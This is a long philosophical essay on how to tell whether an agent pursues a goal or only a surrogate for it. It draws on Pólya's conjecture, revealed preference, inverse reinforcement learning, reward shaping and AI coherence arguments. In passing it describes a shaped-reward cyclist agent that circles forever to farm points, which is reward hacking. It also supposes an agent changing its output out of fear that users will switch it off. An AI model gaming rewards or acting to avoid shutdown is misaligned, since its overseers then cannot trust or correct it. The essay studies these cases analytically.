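# Which goal an agent has when its behavior follows only a substitute for it

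## The question and an example

People explain and predict what others do by ascribing goals to them. A woman runs toward the station because she wants to catch a train, and a chess program gives up a knight because it is playing for a win. A goal, or final goal, is a condition that an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is a condition that an agent pursues because it believes this will help achieve a final goal, as running helps the woman catch her train. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a machine. A goal ascription is a claim that a particular agent has a particular goal, and it can be wrong.

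An agent often has no way to evaluate its goal when it chooses. For example, a doctor who wants a healthy patient goes by a blood test, and a university that wants able students goes by exam marks. A surrogate, or proxy, is the condition that the agent can evaluate and that guides its choices in place of the goal. If an agent has only ever acted on the surrogate, an observer can describe it either as pursuing the goal and using the surrogate as a guide, or as pursuing only the surrogate. The question is what would make one of these descriptions true and the other false.

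### An agent that lists conjectures

Suppose an agent keeps a list of conjectures about whole numbers. Each conjecture claims that every whole number from some starting point onward has a certain property, and a finite calculation can show whether any given number has it. When someone proposes a conjecture, the agent checks the numbers in turn up to one million. If it finds a counterexample, it leaves the conjecture off the list; otherwise, it adds the conjecture. Its users say that the agent wants only true conjectures on the list.

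The test catches many false conjectures. One old claim is that a number n greater than 1 is prime exactly when n divides 2ⁿ − 2. The claim holds up to 340 but fails at 341, which the agent reaches almost at once. The number 341 is 11 × 31, so it is not prime, but it divides 2³⁴¹ − 2. (2¹⁰ is 1,024, or 3 × 341 + 1, so 2³⁴⁰ leaves remainder 1 on division by 341, and 2³⁴¹ leaves remainder 2.)

Pólya's conjecture passes. George Pólya raised the question in 1919, and it concerns how many prime factors a number has, counting repeats: 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, and 1 has none. *On Liouville's Function* (Lehman, 1960) gives the usual formulation. Let λ(n) be +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and let L(x) be the sum of λ(n) for all n from 1 to x. The conjecture is that L(x) is negative or zero for every x from 2 onward. In other words, the numbers up to x with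 an even count of prime factors never outnumber those with an odd count. Up to 10 the two groups tie, with 1, 4, 6, 9 and 10 in the even group and 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 in the odd group. At one million, Lehman gives L(x) as −530, with 499,735 numbers in the even group and 500,265 in the odd group.

C. B. Haselgrove nevertheless disproved the conjecture in 1958, with an indirect argument that used the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of primes. He showed that L(x) is positive for infinitely many x, but his method did not produce any of them. Lehman found the first explicit counterexample, 906,180,359, but said that he could not tell whether it was the smallest. Tanaka (1980), in *A Numerical Investigation on Cumulative Sum of the Liouville Function*, computed the sum up to one billion and found that the smallest counterexample is 906,150,257.

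The sums below one million give no sign of this. By Tanaka's figures, the sum touches zero at 586 and then stays below zero for more than 906 million steps. Mathematicians had made checks much like the agent's. *Sign Changes in Sums of the Liouville Function* reports that Pólya checked to about 1,500, Hansraj Gupta to 20,000 in 1940, and D. H. Lehmer at some point to 600,000. A search to 900 million would also have found no counterexample. Counterexamples remain rare after the first. All those below one billion lie in a stretch about 338,000 numbers long, and *A note on Pólya's observation concerning Liouville's function* reports that Walter Lioen and Jan van de Lune found no others when they scanned up to 250 billion around 1994.

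So the agent has a false conjecture on its list, and its own procedure will never remove it.

### Two ascriptions that fit the same record

According to the truth ascription, the agent's final goal is a list of true conjectures. It looks for conjectures that survive the search because it takes survival as evidence of truth, so survival is at most an instrumental goal. According to the survival ascription, the agent's final goal is a list of conjectures that survive a search up to one million, and it does not care whether they are true.

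Both can be put in numbers. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome to express how good that outcome is by the agent's goal. For the truth ascription, let a true conjecture on the list count +1, a false one −k, and a conjecture left off 0. (The +1 is necessary. An agent that cared only about keeping false conjectures out could leave the list empty.) If the agent gives a conjecture the probability p of being true, the expected utility of listing it is

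p − k(1 − p),

which is positive when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With k = 9, the agent lists a conjecture when it is more than 90 percent sure of it. A counterexample brings p down to zero, so the agent leaves the conjecture off. Provided that the agent thinks well enough of its search, survival lifts p above the threshold, so it lists the conjecture. For the survival ascription, let a survivor on the list count +1 and a non-survivor −1. This agent also lists the survivors and leaves off the rest. The two utility functions recommend the same action in every case the agent has faced.

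The agent's entries include Pólya's conjecture, which is false. This error doesn't show that the agent never cared about truth. An agent that wants truth and has only this search to go on would have made the same entry, since it could not distinguish Pólya's conjecture from the others that survive the search. A longer record would not help either. If the agent judged a thousand more conjectures by the same search, it would make the same entries whether it wanted truth or only wanted conjectures that survive the search.

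The truth ascription can also fit the behavior because it includes an extra belief, that survival is good evidence. An observer who ascribes a different goal can usually still explain the behavior by ascribing different beliefs as well, and for almost any behavior there is some goal that fits.

There are also more than two candidates. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) give the example of a mouse that heads for cheese in a maze. The mouse might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They ask how anyone could tell whether an agent's goal is described by a given set of conditions or by the same set with one more added. "Survival of the search" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that no counterexample exists below one million, or that the search program reports none. If a hardware fault made the program skip a number,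 the second could be true while the first was false.

Another of Rajcic and Søgaard's mice is closer to the conjecture agent. It learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They take this to show that an agent's goal need not be completely encoded inside the agent, because the environment partly defines the goal. The example is less decisive than it looks, because they assume that the mouse is searching for cheese, and someone who thinks it is searching for yellow things would reject that assumption.

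### What turns on the answer

An agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does in every situation, including those it has never faced. The record of its behavior shows only part of this rule, so two accounts of what the agent is pursuing can both fit the whole record and still imply different policies. If they do, there is a separating case, a situation in which pursuing the goal and pursuing the surrogate require different actions.

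A true conjecture has no counterexamples, so it survives any correctly run search, but a false one also survives if its first counterexample is above one million. Such a conjecture doesn't by itself distinguish the two ascriptions, as Pólya's conjecture has just shown, because the agent can't act on a falsehood it doesn't suspect. Pólya's conjecture does distinguish them once someone gives the agent the number 906,150,257 and a calculation it can follow. If the agent wants truth, it should then strike the conjecture from the list, but if it wants survival of the search, it should keep the conjecture, since the search up to one million still finds no counterexample.

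The ascriptions therefore make different predictions outside the observed range, so a user who relies on the list has a practical reason to care which is true. They also differ over which acts count as mistakes. If the agent wants truth, listing Pólya's conjecture was reasonable given the evidence but still a mistake by the agent's own goal. If it wants survival, the entry was and remains correct, and removing it would be the mistake. The users may regret the entry in either case, but they cannot say that the agent went wrong by its own standard and would want to hear about it until they settle which goal it has.

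An agent's goal also affects what information it has reason to seek. An agent that wants truth has reason to look beyond its search whenever doing so takes little enough time. Lehman estimated that computing the sum directly for every number up to one billion would take at least 1,000 hours on an IBM 704, so he worked out a formula that gave L(x) for a single x near 900 million in about 16 minutes. He chose his points partly by guesswork and found a positive value on the seventh trial. A truth-seeking agent with access to that machine would have good use for the formula, and also for Haselgrove's argument, which refutes the conjecture without identifying a counterexample. An agent that wants only survival has no reason to use either. A proof that some conjecture is true would satisfy both agents, however, because it also guarantees survival.

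### How to tell, and what makes it so

The evidential question of how an observer could tell which goal the agent has is easily confused with the constitutive question of what makes it the case that the agent has that goal. Pólya's conjecture illustrates the difference. It is false because counterexamples such as 906,150,257 exist, but Haselgrove could tell in 1958 that it was false, two years before anyone could identify a specific counterexample.

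Giving the agent a counterexample is a good way to gather evidence, but the evidence is fallible. An agent that wants truth might keep Pólya's conjecture because it distrusts whoever supplied the counterexample or makes a mistake in the calculation. An agent that wants survival might drop the conjecture because it fears that its users will otherwise switch it off. Even if we accept that the evidence is fallible, we can still ask what it is evidence of.

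Negative results call for the same care. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network, and argue more broadly that no measure of goal-directedness can be called objective. But each network had learned one task and not the other, and Rajcic and Søgaard knew which. The classifier's failure is therefore evidence about the method and does not show that there was nothing to find. They themselves acknowledge that failing to measure something is no evidence that it is absent.

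The philosopher David Lewis gave the constitutive question its classic form. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, but nothing yet about what he believes, wants or means. The task is to work these out from the physical facts. Lewis uses the all-knowing interpreter to dramatize the question "how do the facts determine these facts?", and insists that he is not describing a real-life investigation. The physical facts are to be taken broadly. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, a defense of Lewis's theory, Elliott (2023) includes Karl's evolutionary ancestry, his potential futures and his counterfactual histories, meaning what would have happened to him if things had gone differently.

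Lewis proposed several constraints on a correct answer, and two of them bear on the conjecture agent. His Rationalization Principle requires that the beliefs and desires we ascribe give the agent good reasons for what it does. Both ascriptions meet this requirement. His Principle of Charity requires, roughly, that the agent's desires be ones that our own basic values would produce if we had its beliefs. This favors truth as the goal, since few people value surviving a search as an end in itself. But Lewis's theory was about persons, and a device that only lists conjectures probably does not share anyone's basic values.

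The main candidate answers each pick out some part of the facts about the agent as the part that fixes its goal:

- The agent has whichever goal best fits and predicts its behavior.
- The agent has the goal that it would go on pursuing if goal and surrogate came apart.
- The agent has the goal that it represents internally, in states that guide what it does.
- The agent has the goal that its internal states were selected for, whether by evolution, learning or training.
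- The agent has the goal that it would endorse on reflection.

Some writers look at both internal representations and dispositions to act. Goldstein and Levinstein do this in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, which asks whether large language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

The candidates can imply different goals for the same agent. Suppose that engineers tried out many designs and kept this one because its lists contained so many true conjectures, but that nothing inside it represents truth, only the result of the search, and that it ignores Tanaka's number when someone supplies it. Its history of selection arguably supports truth as its goal, while its internal states and its response to the counterexample support survival. Lewis assumed that two agents alike in every physical respect, including their history, cannot differ in what they want. But he allowed that the physical facts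 may not settle what an agent wants, and he held that in such cases what it wants is indeterminate.

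## Why almost any behavior fits some goal

Wanting true conjectures and wanting conjectures that survive the search are only two of the goals that would explain the conjecture agent's list. If the agent is perfectly rational, it always takes the action with the highest expected utility by its own goal, so the observer doesn't have to wonder whether it plans badly. Even then, its behavior does very little to narrow down its goal, because every policy maximizes some utility function.

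### A utility function for every policy

Call a complete sequence of situations and actions a history, and let π be any policy. Define

U(h) = 1 if every action in the history h is the one that π selects in that situation, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π is certain to get a utility of 1, and no history has a higher utility, so π is optimal for U.

The conjecture agent leaves the old claim about primes off the list and lists Pólya's conjecture. When a user shows it Tanaka's counterexample, it either stands by its verdict on Pólya's conjecture or reverses it. With two options at each of these three decisions, there are eight possible histories. If the agent stands by its verdict, U assigns 1 to "leave off, list, stand by" and 0 to the other seven. If it had reversed its verdict, the observer would have assigned the 1 to "leave off, list, reverse" instead. A function of this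 kind therefore fits either response, even though the last decision is a separating case for truth and survival. Another such function fits an agent that lists the refuted claim about primes and leaves Pólya's conjecture off.

This version has a small defect, because once the agent departs from π, its utility under U is 0 whatever it does next, so it has no reason to return to the policy. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) avoids this with a function that assigns 1 to each action that matches the policy in the current state and 0 to any other action. An agent that follows the policy for three decisions gets a total of 3. If it departs from the policy at the first decision, it still does best to follow the policy for the other two.

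An observer has to know the agent's whole policy before writing such a function down, so the function gives the observer no new predictions. It doesn't refer to truth or survival, and if it describes a goal at all, that goal is to do exactly what the agent does.

### Choices that no utility function fits

To rationalize behavior is to find a utility function for which the behavior is optimal. Economists have a test for whether a consumer maximizes utility, and a consumer can fail it. That seems impossible if every policy is optimal for some utility function, because an observer could then rationalize anything the consumer did.

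Paul Samuelson began this line of work, the theory of revealed preference, in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938). He wanted to base the theory of demand on what people buy, without assumptions about what goes on in their minds. If a shopper buys bundle A when a different bundle B costs no more, the shopper reveals a preference for A over B. Samuelson's condition, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that the shopper must then never buy B when A costs no more. The following two purchases violate it:

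| Day | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Bundle bought | Its cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 2 | A: 1 apple, 2 loaves | 5 | 4 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 1 | B: 2 apples, 1 loaf | 5 | 4 |

On Monday the shopper chose A when the same money would have bought B and an extra apple. If more is always better, A must have a higher utility than B. On Tuesday the shopper chose B when the same money would have bought A and an extra loaf, so B must have a higher utility than A. No utility function over apples and loaves can satisfy both requirements.

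With more purchases, a conflict can run through a long cycle of bundles that is hard to see. Sydney Afriat gave a complete test in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1967). Suppose that on occasion i the shopper faces the prices pᵢ and buys the bundle xᵢ. By Afriat's theorem, a utility function on which more is better rationalizes a finite set of purchases exactly when there are numbers uᵢ, and positive numbers λᵢ, such that

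uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ)

for every pair of occasions i and j. Here uᵢ is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion i, λᵢ is the value of an extra unit of money on that occasion, and pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ) is how much more bundle j would have cost. In the example, B would have cost 1 less than A on Monday, so the utility of B is at most that of A minus λ₁. By the same reasoning for Tuesday, the utility of A is at most that of B minus λ₂. Adding the two inequalities gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible because both numbers are positive.

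A consumer can fail Afriat's test only because the test restricts the utility function in two ways. First, utility must increase with quantity, which excludes a function that assigns the same number to everything and so makes every purchase optimal. Second, utility can depend only on the quantities of apples and loaves. If it could also depend on the day, the shopper might prefer A on Mondays, perhaps because guests who like bread come then, and B on Tuesdays, and the choices would no longer conflict.

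### How finely to describe the options

Amartya Sen, in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), described ordinary cases in which changing the menu reverses a choice. A polite guest who finds one apple left in the fruit basket takes nothing, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. If the options are described only as "take this apple" and "take nothing", no utility function fits both choices. In another of Sen's examples, a person would rather have tea with an acquaintance than go home, but goes home when the acquaintance offers tea or cocaine, because the offer of cocaine gives the person new information about the acquaintance.

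Neither person seems confused, and their choices are consistent once the options are described in more detail. The guest prefers taking an apple to taking nothing if one will be left, but prefers taking nothing to taking the last apple. Sen concluded that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent from the choices alone. We also have to know something about what the chooser is trying to do, such as which values or norms they follow.

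John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), asked how far such redescription may go. His character Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between home and the mountains, he goes to the mountains, because he thinks staying home would be cowardly. His preferences appear circular. Maurice can reply that staying home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying home after turning down Rome. He ranks the cowardly outcome last and the other first, so his preferences, described this way, are not circular.

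But if Maurice may split outcomes whenever he likes, he can answer any charge of inconsistency, and the requirement that preferences not run in a circle rules nothing out. Broome's solution is to treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Whether Maurice is consistent then depends on whether avoiding cowardice is a good reason for a preference, which no record of his trips can settle. Someone who thinks that reason places no limits on what people may prefer will reject Broome's rule, but will then need another way to stop the splitting.

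The trivial function U treats each history, including the agent's actions, as a separate outcome. So the claim that an agent maximizes utility rules out some behavior only if there is a limit on what counts as an outcome. Suppose an observer assumes that the conjecture agent's utility depends only on the number of true and false entries in the final list and on computing time, with less time always better. No such function fits an agent that adds the same conjecture every morning and removes it every evening without learning anything new, because the agent could have had the same final list in less time. But this limit also rules out the survival ascription, since it doesn't let utility depend on survival. An observer who wants to know whether the agent cares about truth or survival can't answer that by ruling one out in advance, and if utility may depend on either, both ascriptions remain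 possible.

### Zero rewards, rescaling and shaping

Some ambiguity remains even within strict limits, and the research on inverse reinforcement learning describes it exactly. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to collect numerical rewards as it moves from state to state. Inverse reinforcement learning works backward from the behavior to a reward function that explains it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Their basic theorem concerns rewards that depend only on the state, so it already limits what may count as an outcome. An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of rewards, with a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that reduces the weight of a reward for each step of delay. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse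 Reinforcement Learning*, state the theorem as follows. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward of each state, and I is the identity matrix. P_a gives the probability that action a leads from each state to each other state, and P_π gives the same probabilities for the actions π selects. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state for an agent that follows π. The condition therefore means that no action leads, on average, to states of higher value than the action π selects does.

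If every reward is zero, the left side of the condition is zero, so the condition holds for any policy in any environment. An agent that cares about nothing has no reason to change what it does. To avoid such useless answers, Ng and Russell proposed preferring reward functions that make the observed policy beat the alternatives by a wide margin and give nonzero reward to few states. Amin and Singh call this a heuristic because it picks one explanation from many that fit equally well.

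Rescaling causes a milder ambiguity. Adding the same constant to the reward of every state, or multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, does not change the optimal policies. In Amin and Singh's example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) express the same incentives in different units. Utility functions in economics can be rescaled in the same way, and few people would say that two agents want different things because one's rewards are measured in dollars and the other's in cents.

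When rewards can depend on moves between states, an ambiguity arises that bears more directly on goals and surrogates. Designers often help an agent learn by adding rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 at the goal. If a designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction, a step forward gains 2 and a step back loses 1. The rider can then gain 1 point per round trip forever, and does better by never arriving. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm got a similar result in 1998 when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving toward its goal but did not penalize it for driving away. It drove in circles around the starting point.

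Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which additions avoid this problem. Assign each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and for each move from s to s′ add the reward

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the bicycle example, where γ is 1, a step forward that raises the potential by 3 adds 3 to the reward, and stepping back subtracts 3, so a round trip gains nothing from the added rewards. In general, the addition lowers the best long-run value of each action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions and the optimal policies stay the same. Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of added reward is sure to leave the optimal policies unchanged.

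This applies to the conjecture agent if γ is 1 and its reward comes only at the end of each search. We can assign a potential of 0.5 to the state of having checked a conjecture up to 500,000 without finding a counterexample, and 0 to the start and end of the search. The agent then receives an extra 0.5 when it gets halfway and loses 0.5 when it finishes, so the total for any completed search is unchanged. Under the original reward function, getting halfway has value only as a step toward finishing, while under the altered one it brings a reward of its own. Both functions make the same actions optimal. So if an agent that values getting halfway for its own sake really differs from one that values it as a means, an observer can't find the difference by asking which reward function makes the behavior optimal.

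### What more environments can settle

Some of these ambiguities disappear when an observer sees the agent in more than one environment. Amin and Singh separate two reasons why behavior may fail to identify a reward function. Representational unidentifiability comes from rescaling and from the zero reward, and no experiment removes it. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions both make the observed behavior optimal in the environments seen so far but would lead to different behavior in another. The ambiguity between truth and survival as goals is experimental if the observer can arrange a case where the two lead to different behavior.

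In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, has a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. An experimenter can find out which by moving the walls. In one of the altered mazes, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away. This shows that y is rewarding and how its reward compares with that of x.

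Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can make any action lead to any state can recover the reward function almost completely. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose, within each pair, between staying in its current state and moving to the other. The preferred states go on to the next round, as in a knockout tournament, until only the best remains. A similar procedure finds the worst. The experimenter then lets the agent choose between staying in some other state and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 70 percent chance of the best state and a 30 percent chance of the worst, that other state has a reward of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error.

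A single environment is much less informative. Amin and Singh simulated agents in a grid maze of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best method they tried that used only one maze was off by more than 5 on average for the square it misjudged most. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to reduce the ambiguity, and aims to learn rewards that carry over to new tasks.

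How much an observer can learn this way depends on whether rewards attach only to states, as Amin and Singh assume, or also to moves between states. In the second case, potential-based additions remain undetectable in every environment if the discount factor stays fixed. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the result of Ng and colleagues and finds that these are still the only undetectable additions even if the observer already knows certain things about how actions lead to states. Amin and Singh's method also requires the agent to be optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if the observer doesn't know how well the agent plans, observing it in many tasks may not be enough.

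Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to know. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines ambiguity in the data as harmless for a given purpose if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also give the same answer for that purpose. An observer doesn't need to know whether the conjecture agent's goal is truth or survival to predict its future searches, but does need to know this to predict its response to Tanaka's number.

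Experiments face a further difficulty when an agent cannot evaluate its goal. Amin and Singh's optimal agent acts as if it knew where each action leads. To compare how much the conjecture agent values true and false survivors, an experimenter would have to offer it a choice between a list with a true survivor and a list with a false one, and the agent would have to know which was which. It could learn from Tanaka's number that Pólya's conjecture is false, but nobody can set up the choice for a conjecture whose truth is unknown.

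### Coherence and goal-directed behavior

The trivial utility function also matters in a debate about advanced AI. Suppose Maurice's preferences really did run in a circle. He would pay a little to exchange a mountaineering trip for a trip to Rome, a little more to stay at home instead, and a little more to go to the mountains after all. He would end up with the trip he started with and less money. Such arguments, called coherence arguments, are meant to show that an agent whose choices do not maximize expected utility will sometimes give up something for nothing. Some writers inferred that a highly capable AI system, which would not make such mistakes, would be goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains "goal-directed" as consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely.

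Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that a system can maximize a utility function without being goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his argument from two premises, that any behavior maximizes some utility function and that not all behavior is goal-directed. One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches. It maximizes a function that assigns 1 to each twitch at the moment it occurs, and no one can exploit it, but it is hard to see what goal it has.

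The comment accepts that this argument is technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One proposal is to call a system goal-directed only when treating it as a maximizer helps to predict it, and the trivial function never helps with prediction. Other critics would let utility depend only on the state of the world, not on the agent's actions or past events, which rules out the trivial function. A similar limit on outcomes gives Afriat's test its content. Shah agrees that such a limit would strengthen the coherence arguments, but he considers it an extra assumption that needs its own defense. That seems right, because the arguments only rule out an agent losing by its own preferences, whatever those preferences are about.

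Grace replies that coherence arguments still describe a force toward goal-directed behavior. This is a claim about how agents tend to change, so it can be true even if no behavior is strictly incoherent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly separates whether agents are likely to become more coherent from which behavior coherence permits. An agent that keeps spending resources only to end up where it started has a reason to stop, and the people who run it have a reason to make it stop. If such changes add up, agents may come to pursue outcomes more consistently, but the strength of this tendency depends on facts about the agents and their surroundings that coherence arguments don't supply.

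Even a strong tendency toward coherence would not show whether the conjecture agent's goal is truth or survival. An agent that wants true conjectures on its list and an agent that wants surviving ones can both have coherent preferences, so pressure toward coherence gives neither a reason to adopt the other's goal.

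## Flawed pursuit of the goal or competent pursuit of the surrogate

Real agents are not perfectly rational. People forget things, misjudge evidence and give in to temptation, and programs run out of time. When an agent may be choosing badly, an observer has to work out both what it wants and how well it plans, and the two are hard to separate. The conjecture agent may list Pólya's conjecture either because it wants truth and trusts its search too much, or because it wants conjectures that survive the search and is very good at finding them.

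Even a separating case such as Tanaka's number no longer shows which goal the agent has, because an agent that wanted truth but ignored all evidence except its own search would also keep the conjecture on its list.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as a problem with two unknowns. A planner p is a procedure, good or flawed, that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. It includes all of the agent's skill, ignorance and bias. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if

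p(R) = π.

If π is the policy of listing survivors and never removing them, it is compatible with at least two pairs of reward and planner. In one, the reward is for true entries and the planner treats survival as proof. In the other, the reward is for surviving entries and the planner makes no mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment and the agent's whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, so watching the agent for longer can't help. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π.

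This ambiguity is greater than the one that remains when agents are optimal, because a policy rules out no reward functions when the planner is unknown. A perfectly rational agent's policy also fits many reward functions, but it rules out many others.

The theorem matters to anyone who wants to help the agent get what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and others about regret, which is how much a policy loses compared with the best one. Whatever policy the helper adopts, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function. A helper that can't rule out any reward function therefore can't guarantee that its regret will be lower than that.

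The theorem needs only one strange planner, but Armstrong and Mindermann also describe three specific pairs that fit any policy π:

| Pair | What the agent values | How it plans |
|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Nothing: every reward is 0 | It follows π whatever the rewards are |
| (p_g, R_π) | Each action that π selects is worth 1, any other 0 | It takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
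| (−p_g, −R_π) | Each action that π selects is worth −1, any other 0 | It takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

The first agent wants nothing and acts out of habit. The second has the trivial goal described earlier. The third always does what it hates most. To build the third pair, Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R). The two minus signs then cancel, so −p_g(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π.

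### Why simplicity does not help

Nobody would seriously propose any of these three explanations. When a silly explanation fits the data, scientists usually reject it in favor of a simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that the silly pairs are very simple by this measure.

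A program can turn any compatible pair into the policy with one short instruction, by running the planner on the reward function. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A program that has the policy needs only short additions to produce the three silly pairs. To produce R_π, for example, it needs only the rule "return 1 if the action matches, otherwise 0". The silly pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

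A sensible pair, which matches our judgments about what people want and where they go wrong, is probably more complex. It has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. For example, in experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair also has to specify what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied a well-known puzzle about choice under risk in 1974, their participants gave different answers about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The policy doesn't determine the answers to these questions, so a sensible pair contains information that the policy lacks. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex.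 They can't prove it without a formal definition of "sensible", and they think such a definition would probably already solve the problem of finding people's goals.

The argument about reversed rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture. If (p, R) is compatible with a policy, so is (−p, −R), and a program for the second needs only two extra minus signs. So even an observer who had found the right pair could not use simplicity to choose between R and −R. In the reversed version of the truth ascription, the conjecture agent wants false conjectures on its list, and it always takes the action that serves this goal worst.

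This depends on the programming language, because the same object can have a short program in one language and a long one in another. For any two languages, the difference is at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between them, but some pairs of languages make that constant arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the program for the sensible pair is the single character "0" and the programs for all other pairs are enormous. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and limit their claim to languages in which a few basic operations, such as running a planner on a reward function or reversing a sign, need only short programs. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but ordinary programming languages meet this condition. Anyone who designed a language to favor the sensible pair would already have to know which pair that was.

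Penalizing slow programs doesn't help much. The penalty counts against the greedy planner in the second pair, which has to run the policy once for every available action to find the one worth 1. But the planner in the first pair ignores its input and takes no longer than the policy itself.

### The choice between truth and survival

An observer of the conjecture agent could consider only two reward functions, truth and survival, which would rule out the zero reward, R_π, all the reversed rewards and the three silly pairs. The theorem would still apply to the two candidates, and each has a believable planner. Truth's planner is believable because many people who want the truth put too much trust in a test that has served them well. The observer can therefore no longer dismiss the rival explanation as absurd.

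Simplicity slightly favors the survival pair, but for a bad reason. The survival pair has to describe the search only once, in the reward function, while the truth pair has to describe truth in the reward function and the search in the planner. The truth pair is only a little longer if the description of the environment supplies which conjectures are true. It is much longer if the program has to work this out, because no program can do that for every conjecture of this kind. The same comparison would favor the surrogate for a doctor who goes by a blood test, since "wants a good test result" is shorter than "wants a healthy patient and relies on the test". We don't conclude that doctors care only about test results, because a doctor also asks about symptoms, orders scans and distrusts a sample that the lab has mishandled. The goal of health explains all of these habits, while the surrogate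 explanation needs an addition for each one. The conjecture agent has only one test, so its behavior provides no such evidence to weigh against the shorter description.

### Counting the mistakes

An observer might try to settle the question by counting mistakes. Suppose the conjecture agent has judged 100 conjectures and mathematicians have since settled all of them. Eight turned out to be false although they survive the search up to one million, and the agent listed all eight. For the other 92, the correct decision is the same whether the agent is listing true conjectures or ones that survive the search. The agent got two of these wrong by leaving true conjectures off the list. So 98 of its decisions match the surrogate and 90 match the goal.

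The simplest assumption is that the agent makes errors at random, with the same probability at each decision. The error rate that fits best is 2 percent if it wants survivors and 10 percent if it wants truth. The log-likelihood, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of the whole record, is then

survival: 98 ln 0.98 + 2 ln 0.02 ≈ −9.8

truth: 90 ln 0.90 + 10 ln 0.10 ≈ −32.5

The difference of 22.7 means that the record is about seven billion times as probable if the agent wants survivors.

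This argument assumes that errors are random. Eight of the ten errors that count against truth as the goal are the eight false survivors. If the agent made errors at random 10 percent of the time, the chance that it would get all eight wrong would be 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. But a truth-seeking agent that relied on the search would get exactly those eight wrong.

A third explanation is that the agent wants truth, always treats survival as proof, and otherwise errs 2 percent of the time. It predicts the same action as the survival explanation in all 100 cases, so its log-likelihood is also −9.8. If the observer thought the survival explanation twice as likely as this one before seeing the record, it is still twice as likely afterward.

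Like the survival explanation, the third explanation has only one adjustable number, the rate of slips, and it is an obvious possibility for an agent that has no other test. Someone might still object that it is made to fit the data. The objection has some merit, because an observer who accepts a convenient systematic error for every candidate goal will never rule one out. Which explanation wins depends on which systematic errors the observer is prepared to consider, and the observer can't settle that from the record.

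### Beliefs as a further unknown

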